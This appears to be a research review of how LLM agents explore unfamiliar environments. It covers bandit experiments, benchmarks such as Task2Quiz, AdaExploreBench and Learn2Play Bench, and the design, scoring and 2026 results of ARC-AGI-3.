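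These are four different failures: not looking, looking in ways that yield little information, ignoring the findings, and stopping at a strategy that partly works. A low score doesn't show which one occurred, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a more thorough search would find the note but wouldn't help an agent that has already read it.

### Slot-machine tests

The simplest test of exploration is the *multi-armed bandit*, a slot machine with several arms. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a version with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. Before each press, the model read a description of the problem and the results so far.

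In five of ten 100-round runs with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half. A strategy of trying each button once and then always pressing the one with the highest average reward so far failed this way in 48% of runs, and the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm did in 2%. More time didn't help GPT-4. In more than 60% of its 500-round runs, it abandoned the best button early.

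The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a table of each button's average payout that the harness had calculated. Without the table, the failure rate in the second half rose from 3% to 12%. Some other prompts led to too much exploration. When GPT-4 had to give a probability for each button, it pressed all five about equally often and never settled on the best one.

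Newer models do better, at least on an easier version of the task. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) offered models three options that paid 75, 50 and 25, with no randomness in the main results, and supplied the averages. They measured regret as a share of the maximum, so always choosing the best option scores 0, always choosing the worst scores 1, and choosing at random scores about 0.5. They also varied the options' names, using either meaningless strings such as "f4tjo5" or the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which were either correct or had the top and bottom swapped. The table shows the range across three scenarios.

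| Chooser | Meaningless names | Correct rank names | Swapped rank names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |
| UCB, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With meaningless names, Gemini and Qwen matched or nearly matched UCB. With swapped names, Qwen and OLMo did much worse than random choice, because they kept choosing the option named "Highest" and hardly tried the others. The rank names mostly didn't mislead Gemini, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing recommendation task where the misleading names drew on knowledge of the world. With only ten runs per condition, small differences mean little, but chance can't explain a jump from 0.16 to 0.90. When names were misleading, warning the models that they might be usually helped, but by very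 inconsistent amounts.

Qwen and OLMo also explored much more when the rewards were negative (−25, −50 and −75) than when they were positive (75, 50 and 25), although the gaps between the options were the same. Apparently, a positive first result was enough for the models to stop exploring.

Other tests from 2026 still found models settling too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two other agents to delegate work to in each of 50 rounds. They usually committed to one within the first few rounds, and often to the worse one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, mostly changed how the behaviour looked and left the underlying strategy in place. Training models on bandits can lower their regret, but *When Greedy Wins* (2025) questions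 whether this reflects a robust exploration strategy.

### Not looking

Unlike in a bandit problem, an agent in a house or a file system has to find its options before it can choose among them. The clearest evidence that some models don't try to comes from the task-free exploration test by Ye and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 used 62 to 98 of its 100 steps on average, depending on the world, and found most of what was there. GPT-4.1 stopped after 25 to 51 steps and found about half. The small Qwen models found much less, and often got stuck in loops or stopped early. The differences suggest that failing to explore is a weakness of particular models rather than of language models in general.

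An agent can also finish its task without learning much about its surroundings. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, introduced a test for this called Task2Quiz. It has 30 text worlds made of rooms, doors, containers and keys, and works in two stages:

1. The agent carries out a set of tasks that together lead through all the reachable rooms and objects.
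2. It then answers questions about the world, 1,967 in all. They ask where things are, which rooms connect, in which direction they lie, which key fits which lock, and whether something is locked or open.

A program generates the answers from the world's source data, so no person or model has to grade them. If the agent never took the action that would have revealed a fact, such as trying to open a box, the correct answer is that the question can't be answered.

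GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B completed only 34% of the tasks but answered 59% of the questions correctly. GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 fell between these two on both measures. Task success is therefore a poor indicator of what an agent knows. GPT-5.1 scored highest on questions about locations (63%) and lowest on questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked (36%). An agent can often learn a location from a single observation, but it has to interact with an object to discover its hidden properties.

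Liu and colleagues conclude that too little exploration is the main bottleneck, but their scoring makes this hard to establish. An agent that never touched a box gets full marks for answering that it can't know whether the box is locked. A low score on properties could therefore mean that the agent guessed when it should have said it couldn't know, or that it forgot what it had seen. This scoring may also have helped Qwen3-32B, since an agent that completes fewer tasks probably faces more questions whose correct answer is "can't be answered". Task2Quiz gives good evidence that an agent's task success and its knowledge of the environment can diverge, but only weak evidence about why.

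### Looking without learning much

AdaExploreBench, by Wang and colleagues, tests whether agents can design their own experiments. Each of its 256 episodes gives the agent a job. In one, the agent is a production planner who decides whether to keep the current sequence for a work order, change it, pay for overtime or move the work to another line. These four actions always run from mildest to strongest.

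Eight numbers describe each case, such as the hours of labour remaining and the trend in the line's output. Only three of them matter, and a hidden rule turns those three into a score that decides which action pays best. The agent knows that the rule belongs to one of four families:

- a weighted sum of the three factors
- a rule where every condition must hold, so the weakest one decides
- a rule where any one condition is enough, so the strongest one decides
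- a rule that checks the factors in a fixed order of priority

The agent doesn't know which family applies, which factors matter or whether the rule will change. It decides 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, it may invent up to 16 cases, called *probes*, and see what every action would earn in each. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. A new factor replaces one of the relevant ones, and the effect of another relevant factor reverses. The harness deletes past cases from the agent's context and keeps only the rewards, so nearly all the detailed evidence comes from the agent's probes.

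The main score is *calibrated accuracy*, which gives partial credit for nearly optimal actions. Random choice scores 0% and perfect play scores 100%. The table's last column shows how well the agent's account of the rule change matched the actual change.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Distinct probes per episode | Change recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 47.6% |
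| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 13 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 5 | 6.3% |

Wang and colleagues changed one condition at a time to find out what limited the models. Average scores across six models rose by 9.4 points when the harness kept past cases and their results in the context, and by 6.2 points when the rule never changed. With a seventh model, Qwen3.5-9B, included, the gains are 10.3 and 5.3 points. The comparisons did not include Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model, so they don't show what limits it.

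The extra evidence didn't help every model. Qwen3.8-27B lost 3.9 points, probably because it relied too much on the free evidence. The model cut its probes from 42 to 17 per episode and almost never repeated an old probe after the rule had changed, so it had little chance of detecting that its evidence was out of date.

Across the eight models, those that probe more tend to score higher, with a correlation of 0.92. But when seven of the models were required to probe before every batch, the average number of distinct probes rose from 43 to 63 and scores changed by −1.4 points, which is within the range of chance. GPT-6 Sol lost 7.9 points. Better models evidently choose to probe more, but the number of probes doesn't explain why they are better.

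Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that many probes are uninformative. Suppose overtime is worthwhile only if the labour backlog and the machine delay are both high. An agent starts from a case where both are low, raises only the delay, and sees no change. It could repeat this with ten different delays and become more and more convinced that the delay doesn't matter. A single probe that raises both would show the agent that it might be wrong.

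This explanation is plausible, but it rests on ruling out alternatives, because nobody measured how informative the probes were. It also can't explain GPT-6 Sol's loss. Extra probes can't remove information the agent already has, so the forced probes may have hurt by lengthening the context or distracting the model from better evidence.

Among the six models that had learned something before the rule change, scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. Their scores were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level in the last two batches. Models identified 33.5% of the factors that were added or removed, but only 10.8% of the factors whose direction reversed. In 36% of episodes, the agent described exactly the same factors and directions at the end as before the change.

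### Ignoring what it found

One episode shows how an agent can miss a reversal even after collecting the right evidence. GPT-6 Sol had correctly learned that a rising output trend called for a milder action, but then the rule changed and a rising trend called for a stronger one. The agent ran two probes that differed only in this trend, which was the right experiment. With the higher trend, the reward for overtime rose from −0.08 to 0.12, and the reward for resequencing, a milder option, fell from 0.67 to 0.51. The agent kept its old belief anyway. In the next batch, it chose the strongest action for a case with a steeply falling trend and earned −0.33, when the best action would have earned 0.5. It still reported the old rule at the end of the episode.

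Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this failure on a larger scale in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting the complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. In two benchmarks, they added a file called solution.sh to the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday tasks in simulated apps, they added a command described in its help text as returning the complete solution. They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and fine-tuned versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning.

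| Benchmark | Agent saw the solution | Agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% of runs |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

Engländer and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for why agents often failed to use a solution file. The file's name made little difference. On SWE-Bench, agents used the file in only 7% of runs even when it was named as the solution to the task and the file to read first. Agents were also able to use the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's rate of use rose from 37% to 53% when it was reminded to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant, and to 95% when the prompt told it to run the file.

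Suspicion of a trap doesn't seem to be why the agents ignored the solution either. In these cases, a second language model read what the agents wrote after seeing the solution and found no such suspicion. On SWE-Bench, the agent's reasoning didn't mention the solution at all in about 97% or more of these cases.

Agents may also have ignored the file containing the answer because using it looked like cheating, which developers may have trained them to avoid. The judging model found an agent saying that it preferred its own approach in at most 5% of the cases where an agent ignored the file, but a trained habit need not appear in the written reasoning. Agents might respond better to an unexpected clue that helps without giving the answer, such as an error log. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these models disregard planted solutions, but weaker evidence that they disregard useful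 unexpected information in general.

The agent's setup strongly affected how often it used the planted solution. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. On SWE-Bench, adding a dedicated file-editing tool in one harness raised the share of tasks gpt-oss-120b solved from 46.9% to 50.9%, but lowered its use of the planted solution from 17.4% to 11.3%. An agent with a special tool for the expected next step may have less reason to look around.

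Narrow training had a similar effect. A version of Command A trained on AppWorld-style tasks succeeded on 44% of first attempts in AppWorld, compared with 35% for a version trained on more varied command-line tasks. But the narrowly trained version used the planted solution in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the other.

Paying attention to the environment seems to help agents even when nobody has planted a solution in it. On the ordinary Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b solved 40.0% of tasks with the basic prompt and 44.5% with one that told it to explore and to investigate every file it found. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of training a model to do this, but none increased its use of the solutions it discovered. They did not test any leading model from late 2026, so the size of the problem in those models is unknown.

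### Stopping at a strategy that partly works

In *Learn2Play Bench*, by Li and colleagues, agents play text games with hidden rules. They play each game repeatedly, which shows whether they keep improving after a first success. Each game states the goal and lists the available actions. In *Poisoner*, the player serves dishes to a king and must infer his tastes from what he accepts and rejects. In *GemForge*, the player combines ingredients into increasingly valuable gems.

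Fifteen games last five episodes. The five hardest last ten and count three times as much, so they make up half of the overall score. A score of 100 corresponds to a reference result, which is the proven maximum in most games and an estimate in others. Every agent plays each game in three separate runs, and four metrics summarise the results:

- *Max* is the score of the best episode in each run, averaged over the runs.
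- *Mean* is the average over all episodes.
- *Learning gain* is the average of the last three episodes minus the average of the first three, or two and two in the shorter games.
- *Learning slope* is the number of points gained per episode, according to a straight line fitted to all of them.

*GemForge* provides the clearest example of stopping early. Claude Opus 5 explored and made good use of what it found, but after one failed combination it wrote down that it should never combine third-tier gems. As a result, it never tested the combinations that could have proved this rule wrong. It treated its list of recipes as complete and repeated a plan worth 426 points, when the maximum was 791.

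Some of the other lost points had nothing to do with exploration. In *Haunted Inn*, where certain guests must not stay in certain rooms or next to each other, Opus 5 stated the relevant rules correctly but then gave each guest the first room that worked, which left no safe room for the last guest.

Summaries can make it harder for an agent to abandon a premature rule. In another run of *GemForge*, a method called EvoTest rewrote the agent's instructions between episodes. After the only fusion the agent had tried failed, the new instructions banned all fusions of that kind, including one that would have worked. If the harness keeps the complete record, the agent can see that the rule is based on a single failure.

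Complete records weren't the best choice for every model. With Kimi K3, they beat five other ways of handling past experience on all four metrics. With Opus 5, EvoTest had a higher Max (66.1 vs. 60.9) and Mean (51.3 vs. 48.2) than complete records, and a method that stores general lessons had a slightly larger learning gain. A flexible coding harness beat all of these methods. Opus 5 reached a Max of 74.5 in OpenCode and 81.8 in Claude Code, where it could decide when to reread earlier results, run a calculation or check a plan.

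### Agents compared with people

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface, without AI tools or code. The table compares them with some of the agents. "Best player" means the person with the highest peak in each game, so it combines different people across the 20 games.

| Player | Max | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best player per game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
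| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Top five players per game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Average player | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

Opus 5.5 had the best Max and Mean of the 11 models that Li and colleagues compared in OpenCode. The best human players had a Max 4.2 points higher than its 80.1, but their Mean was 7.5 points lower. Different strategies raise the two metrics. Suppose one player scores 20, 30, 90, 25 and 40 in five episodes, and another scores 50, 55, 60, 60 and 60. The first has the higher Max, 90 to 60, and the second has the higher Mean, 57 to 41. A player who tries something new in every episode tends to have a lower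 Mean than one who repeats a reliable strategy, but needs only one success to get a higher Max.

The records of play fit this explanation. In games that stayed the same, the similarity between the top three players' action sequences from one episode to the next averaged 0.54, where 1 means identical. For Opus 5 with the six memory methods, it was 0.66. After a drop in score, people reached a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time, and the agents did so 22% of the time. But the human figure comes from only 39 drops, so that difference could be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out the agents with the best scores.

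The comparison of peak scores favors humans. For each game, Li and colleagues chose the person with the highest peak score from at least 21 people, while an agent's Max is an average over three runs. Choosing the best of 21 runs would raise the agents' figures too. Nearly all the agents in coding harnesses also scored far above the average player. The results show that the best players in a group can still find strategies that a typical run of a strong agent misses, but not that people in general learn these games better.

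Results also depended on the type of game. The best human players did better than Opus 5.5 at *GemForge*, where success depends on finding new combinations, but Opus 5.5 did better at *Model Auditor*, where the player must predict the output of an unknown machine. Successful agents in *Model Auditor* wrote programs to infer the machine's rules, while some people stopped testing the machine after the first few episodes.

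### When the surface changes but the rule does not

In ten of the games, visible details such as the menu or guests change in every episode while the underlying rule stays the same. Li and colleagues compared these games with versions that repeated the same details for ten episodes. An agent can improve in the repeated version by memorising what worked, so the difference in learning slope between the two versions shows how much of its progress depended on memorisation.

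| Agent | Same details each time | New details each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Kimi K3 in OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Three of these agents learned only about half as fast when the details changed, while Opus 5 slowed only a little and Qwen 3.8 Max did not slow at all. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested twice, and changing the details no longer slowed it when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. However, when the details stayed the same, it learned more slowly in Codex than in the other test, so the harness may have changed how it learned from repetition more than how well it transferred a rule.

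In *Poisoner*, for example, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five episodes, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Kimi K3 instead compared the dishes the king had accepted, concluded that sourness didn't matter, and tested temperature and then salt. A conclusion about salt is more useful than one about menu position because it still applies when the menu changes.

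## ARC-AGI-3: design, scoring and results

ARC-AGI-3 tests how an agent copes when nobody has told it the rules or the goal. It consists of 135 small handmade video games, each with its own rules. The ARC Prize Foundation released it on March 25, 2026, when the best AI models scored at most 0.5%. By November 17 the top score was 100%, although that figure depends heavily on the software around the model.

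### How the games work

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and each cell is one of 16 colours. Nothing changes between turns, so the player can think for as long as it likes before acting. A game uses some of seven possible actions: five keys, an undo button and a click, which can target any of the 4,096 cells.

Language models receive the grid as text. The prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise explains only how to reply. The agent knows which actions are available, but not what they do or what winning involves. The only reward is advancing to the next level.

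ARC-AGI-3 differs from most of the tests in earlier sections because it gives agents no stated goal. Agents in Learn2Play Bench had to discover the rules, but they knew what they were trying to achieve. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 can know what every key does and still not know what it is supposed to achieve.

The designers followed several rules:

- A game may rely only on basic knowledge, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.
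- It may not contain letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go".
- It has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows the player how the game works, and later ones combine what the player has learned.
- It has several mechanics, because a single puzzle that only gets bigger would not require new learning.

The ban on familiar pictures removes the kind of knowledge that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' platform game.

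The designers also checked that luck would not be enough to win. They had a program play the games at random for up to a million steps, and required that it not beat any level after the introductory one. To check levels against the limit of one random win in 10,000 attempts, they mapped the positions a player can reach in a level and used the map to estimate how often random play would win.

The 25 public games are a demonstration. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The hidden games are harder, and only scores on them are official. A high score on the public games can mean very little. ARC Prize published a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human players' moves. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by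 Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported 98.98% on the public games with a custom harness. If a game went badly, the team reran it with a stronger model and kept the better result. The best official score they listed for the semi-private games was 7.78%.

### Testing the games on people

ARC Prize tried out 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid each player $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. Players got no instructions and only one attempt at each game, with a soft limit of 20 minutes. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes.

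ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put humans at 100% and frontier AI at 0.26%, but the two figures measure different things. The AI figure is an average score. The human figure means that at least two people solved each game, and a typical person does much worse. In the public-game results listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest.

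### How the score works

The score is called *Relative Human Action Efficiency*, or RHAE. It compares the number of actions the agent took to finish a level, a, with a human baseline, h. Reasoning and running calculations don't count as actions. The score for a level is

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets (1/2)², or 25%. One that needs ten times as many gets 1%, and an unfinished level scores zero.

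Later levels count for more. With n levels, the score for the game is

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

where S₁ is the score for level 1, and so on. This score also has a ceiling, which is the share of the total weight that belongs to the levels the agent finished. In a game with five levels, an agent that plays the first three at human pace and then gets stuck earns (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Playing those three levels faster would not raise its score. The overall result is the average over all games.

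The public games have between six and ten levels. In a ten-level game, finishing the first three at human pace earns only 11%. An agent that finished only the first level of every six-level game, at human pace, would score 4.8%, far more than the March models did.

### What the scoring rules reward

Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error more heavily. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit instead of half. Squaring also makes progress look more sudden. An agent that goes from four times the human action count to twice that count raises its level score from about 6% to 25%, so part of the steep rise in 2026 comes from the formula.

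To save money, ARC Prize cuts an agent off when it reaches five times the human baseline number of actions on a level, and the agent loses every later level as well. ARC Prize argues that the limit hardly affects the score because a level finished that slowly would earn less than 4% anyway. This is true of the level itself, but not of the levels after it. For example, an agent that needs six times the baseline to finish the first of five levels and then plays the other four at human pace would score about 93% without the limit and zero with it.

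The original rules capped each level at 100% and took the second-best player as the baseline. ARC Prize changed both in April. Under the old cap, a player who beat the baseline easily on four levels of a five-level game but took twice as long on the third would score 85%. A cap of 115% raises this to 97%, because the fast levels partly make up for the slow one. The formula above, which comes from *ARC-AGI-3*, caps the ratio before squaring it, so a level can earn up to 132% and the same player would score 100%. However, the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give the maximum for a level as 115%.

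Under either version, an agent must finish every level to get a perfect score, but it can be slower than humans on some levels. ARC Prize nevertheless describes a perfect score as matching human pace on every level.

The baseline is now the median number of actions among players who finished the level. Suppose ten people try a game with a single level and five finish it, using 50, 60, 80, 100 and 200 actions. The baseline is 80. Three of the finishers score 100%, the other two score 64% and 16%, and the five who gave up score zero. The ten people average 38%, even though the baseline comes from their own results.

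OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, since it published the estimate next to its own GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3%. But the estimate is believable because people finished only 42% of their attempts.

The selection is strongest on the last levels, which also carry the most weight. In the hardest public game, only two of 14 people completed the final level, and the rules use the slower of the two as the baseline. An agent that scores 100% therefore plays about as efficiently as a typical person who finishes the whole game, which is a much higher standard than matching the average person.

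### How models failed in May

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of the two models playing the public games and found three recurring kinds of failure.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container and another applied the paint. It never connected these two findings, and it scored zero.

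The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated the paint game as a falling-sand simulation and a game about combining keys as Breakout.

In other cases a model won a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus 4.7 kept its theory and never recovered. This resembles the credit assignment problem, because success on the first level seemed to confirm all of the agent's assumptions.

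The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and act on it, whether or not the theory was right. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas but did not commit to any. In a game with mirrored movement, it correctly identified the mirroring, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize had coding agents compare each model's reasoning with a written solution, then checked the findings by hand. It did not count how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special test mode because the standard mode did not return it. The harness probably contributed to the failures. OpenAI found in July that the official harness deleted its models' private reasoning after every action, and a model that has to rebuild its theory each turn will appear unable to commit to one.

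### Scores from March to November

ARC Prize now publishes results for two setups. The *standard harness* is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The *provider adapter*, which ARC Prize introduced in September, also keeps the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses the history when it gets too long. The next section explains why the choice of setup affects results so much.

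The table shows scores on the semi-private games. Most come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives the dates but not the setup. The July scores are presumably from the standard harness, since the adapter did not exist yet. The standard-harness scores for October and November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
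| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the rise happened without the adapter, which explains only the last step to 100%. On the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in less than eight months. The ranking also depends on the setup, since GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter but trails Claude Fable 5.2 by 11 points on the standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the benchmark as saturated at 99.9%, which is true only with the adapter.

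ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks down the September result by how much the model reasoned before acting. On the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it was 96.7% even with reasoning turned off. The best standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $470 for each of the 55 games, and the best adapter run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

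Developers may have trained these models on similar games. The format has been public since March, and ARC Prize cannot inspect a company's training data. But the hidden games mostly have different mechanics from the public games, so a model could not have reached these scores by memorising the public ones.

### Smaller models

The largest models approached 100%, but many smaller ones released in the same months scored below 6%. The table compares some of them and also shows their scores on ARC-AGI-2, where the solver sees every example at once and has nothing to explore.

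| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21 | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 17 | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark Open | October 15 | 57.5% | 0.4% |
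| Mercury 3 Preview | October 19 | 61.8% | 0.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are two points apart on the static puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. A model that is good at inferring a rule from given examples evidently can't always collect the examples itself. Some of the gap could come from differences in harness, though, because ARC Prize does not state which one each model used.

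The scoring also magnifies differences in how reliably agents complete levels. Suppose an agent plays a six-level game at human pace but has a fixed chance of completing each level, and cannot continue once it fails. It will score 9% on average if that chance is 50%, 64% if it is 90%, and 96% if it is 99%. The low scores in the table therefore don't show that the models learn nothing, since a model can complete some levels and still score low. For the same reason, a moderate improvement in a small model could raise its score sharply.

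### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even once AI could finish the games. The baseline is demanding because it excludes everyone who failed the level.

RHAE barely reflects this lead, because an agent that finishes every level in half as many actions as humans scores 100%, the same as one that only matches them. The benchmark can no longer distinguish better agents from the best current ones, at least with the adapter.

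It is less clear that Astra explores better than people do. The action count includes both the actions a player takes to learn how the game works and those it takes to carry out a plan. Astra could think for any length of time between actions and plan a route without a wasted step. The human players had no scratch pad and were paid per game within a 90-minute session, so they had good reason to try things quickly rather than think them through. Comparing both with the shortest possible solution to each level would help separate exploration from execution. ARC Prize estimated those solutions when it tested the games on people.

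### The offline competition

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition for agents that anyone can reproduce. Agents have no internet access during the test, which excludes models such as GPT and Claude, and winners must publish their code. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs placed first in the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56% in the December 4 results. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

The methods had changed completely since a small preview contest in the summer of 2025. The winner of that contest, a small image-processing network, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions were likely to change the picture, and concentrated on those. The runner-up, which scored 6.71%, built a map of the states it had visited. Both searched as much of the game as possible in the hope of finding a win, much like the novelty methods for Montezuma's Revenge.

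By June 2026 the three leading entries all used open language models. Tufa Labs' agent, which ARC Prize placed first at that stage, ran a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and played by writing and running Python code. The team reported that tools they had built by hand made the model perform worse. They credited their gains to better base models and to giving the model the game as an image as well as text.

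*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It used a 176-billion-parameter Qwen model, compressed to run on a single graphics card, and had nine hours to complete the test. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a short series of actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which guesses it has ruled out. It does not train on the test games. Frieder credits the result to many separate design and training choices, none of which was decisive.

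These entries used open models and little hardware but scored far higher than most of the small models in the table above, which suggests that the small models' low scores depend a lot on their setup. However, the entrants built their agents specifically for ARC-AGI-3, and the official leaderboard is meant to exclude such agents. The competition also has its own set of games. Nobody has run the same small model with and without this preparation on the same hidden games, so it is unclear how much the preparation adds.

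### What the games leave out

ARC Prize states that ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow format and deterministic, closed-ended games, and that it does not represent the complexity of the real world. Each of these limits makes exploration easier. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so an agent can learn from one test what would take many tests if results were random. A closed-ended game has a designed solution, and the game shows players when they have found it. Players can also restart a level after a mistake, and in some games they can undo a single action.

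Real tasks often have none of these advantages. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% in November, made no sales in Andon Labs' test with real businesses. That test had no levels, so the model couldn't use finishing one as a sign that it was on the right track.

ARC Prize considers Astra's results a major milestone but not proof of general intelligence. According to Faisal, the organization plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require an agent to come up with new ideas.

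## Adapting during a task through memory and models written as code

Suppose an agent in a new game presses an unknown key, and an orange square moves four cells to the right. The agent guesses that the key always does this and presses it again, but the square is now touching a grey line and doesn't move. The agent now guesses that the key moves the square right unless something grey is in the way. It tests this rule at another grey line, writes it down, and uses it to plan a route around the grey lines.

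The agent's weights do not change during a task, so everything it learns is in the text it works from. How well it adapts therefore depends on what its harness keeps and how the agent later finds the relevant part.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted

The official ARC-AGI-3 harness used to delete a model's private reasoning after every action. According to OpenAI, the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes accompanying them, but not the plans and insights behind them. In the example, it would see its two presses of the key, but perhaps not its hypothesis about the grey lines.

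The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most about 42 screens. A single level can take nearly that many actions, so an agent could soon lose the messages from the early levels, which are meant to teach the rules for the later ones.

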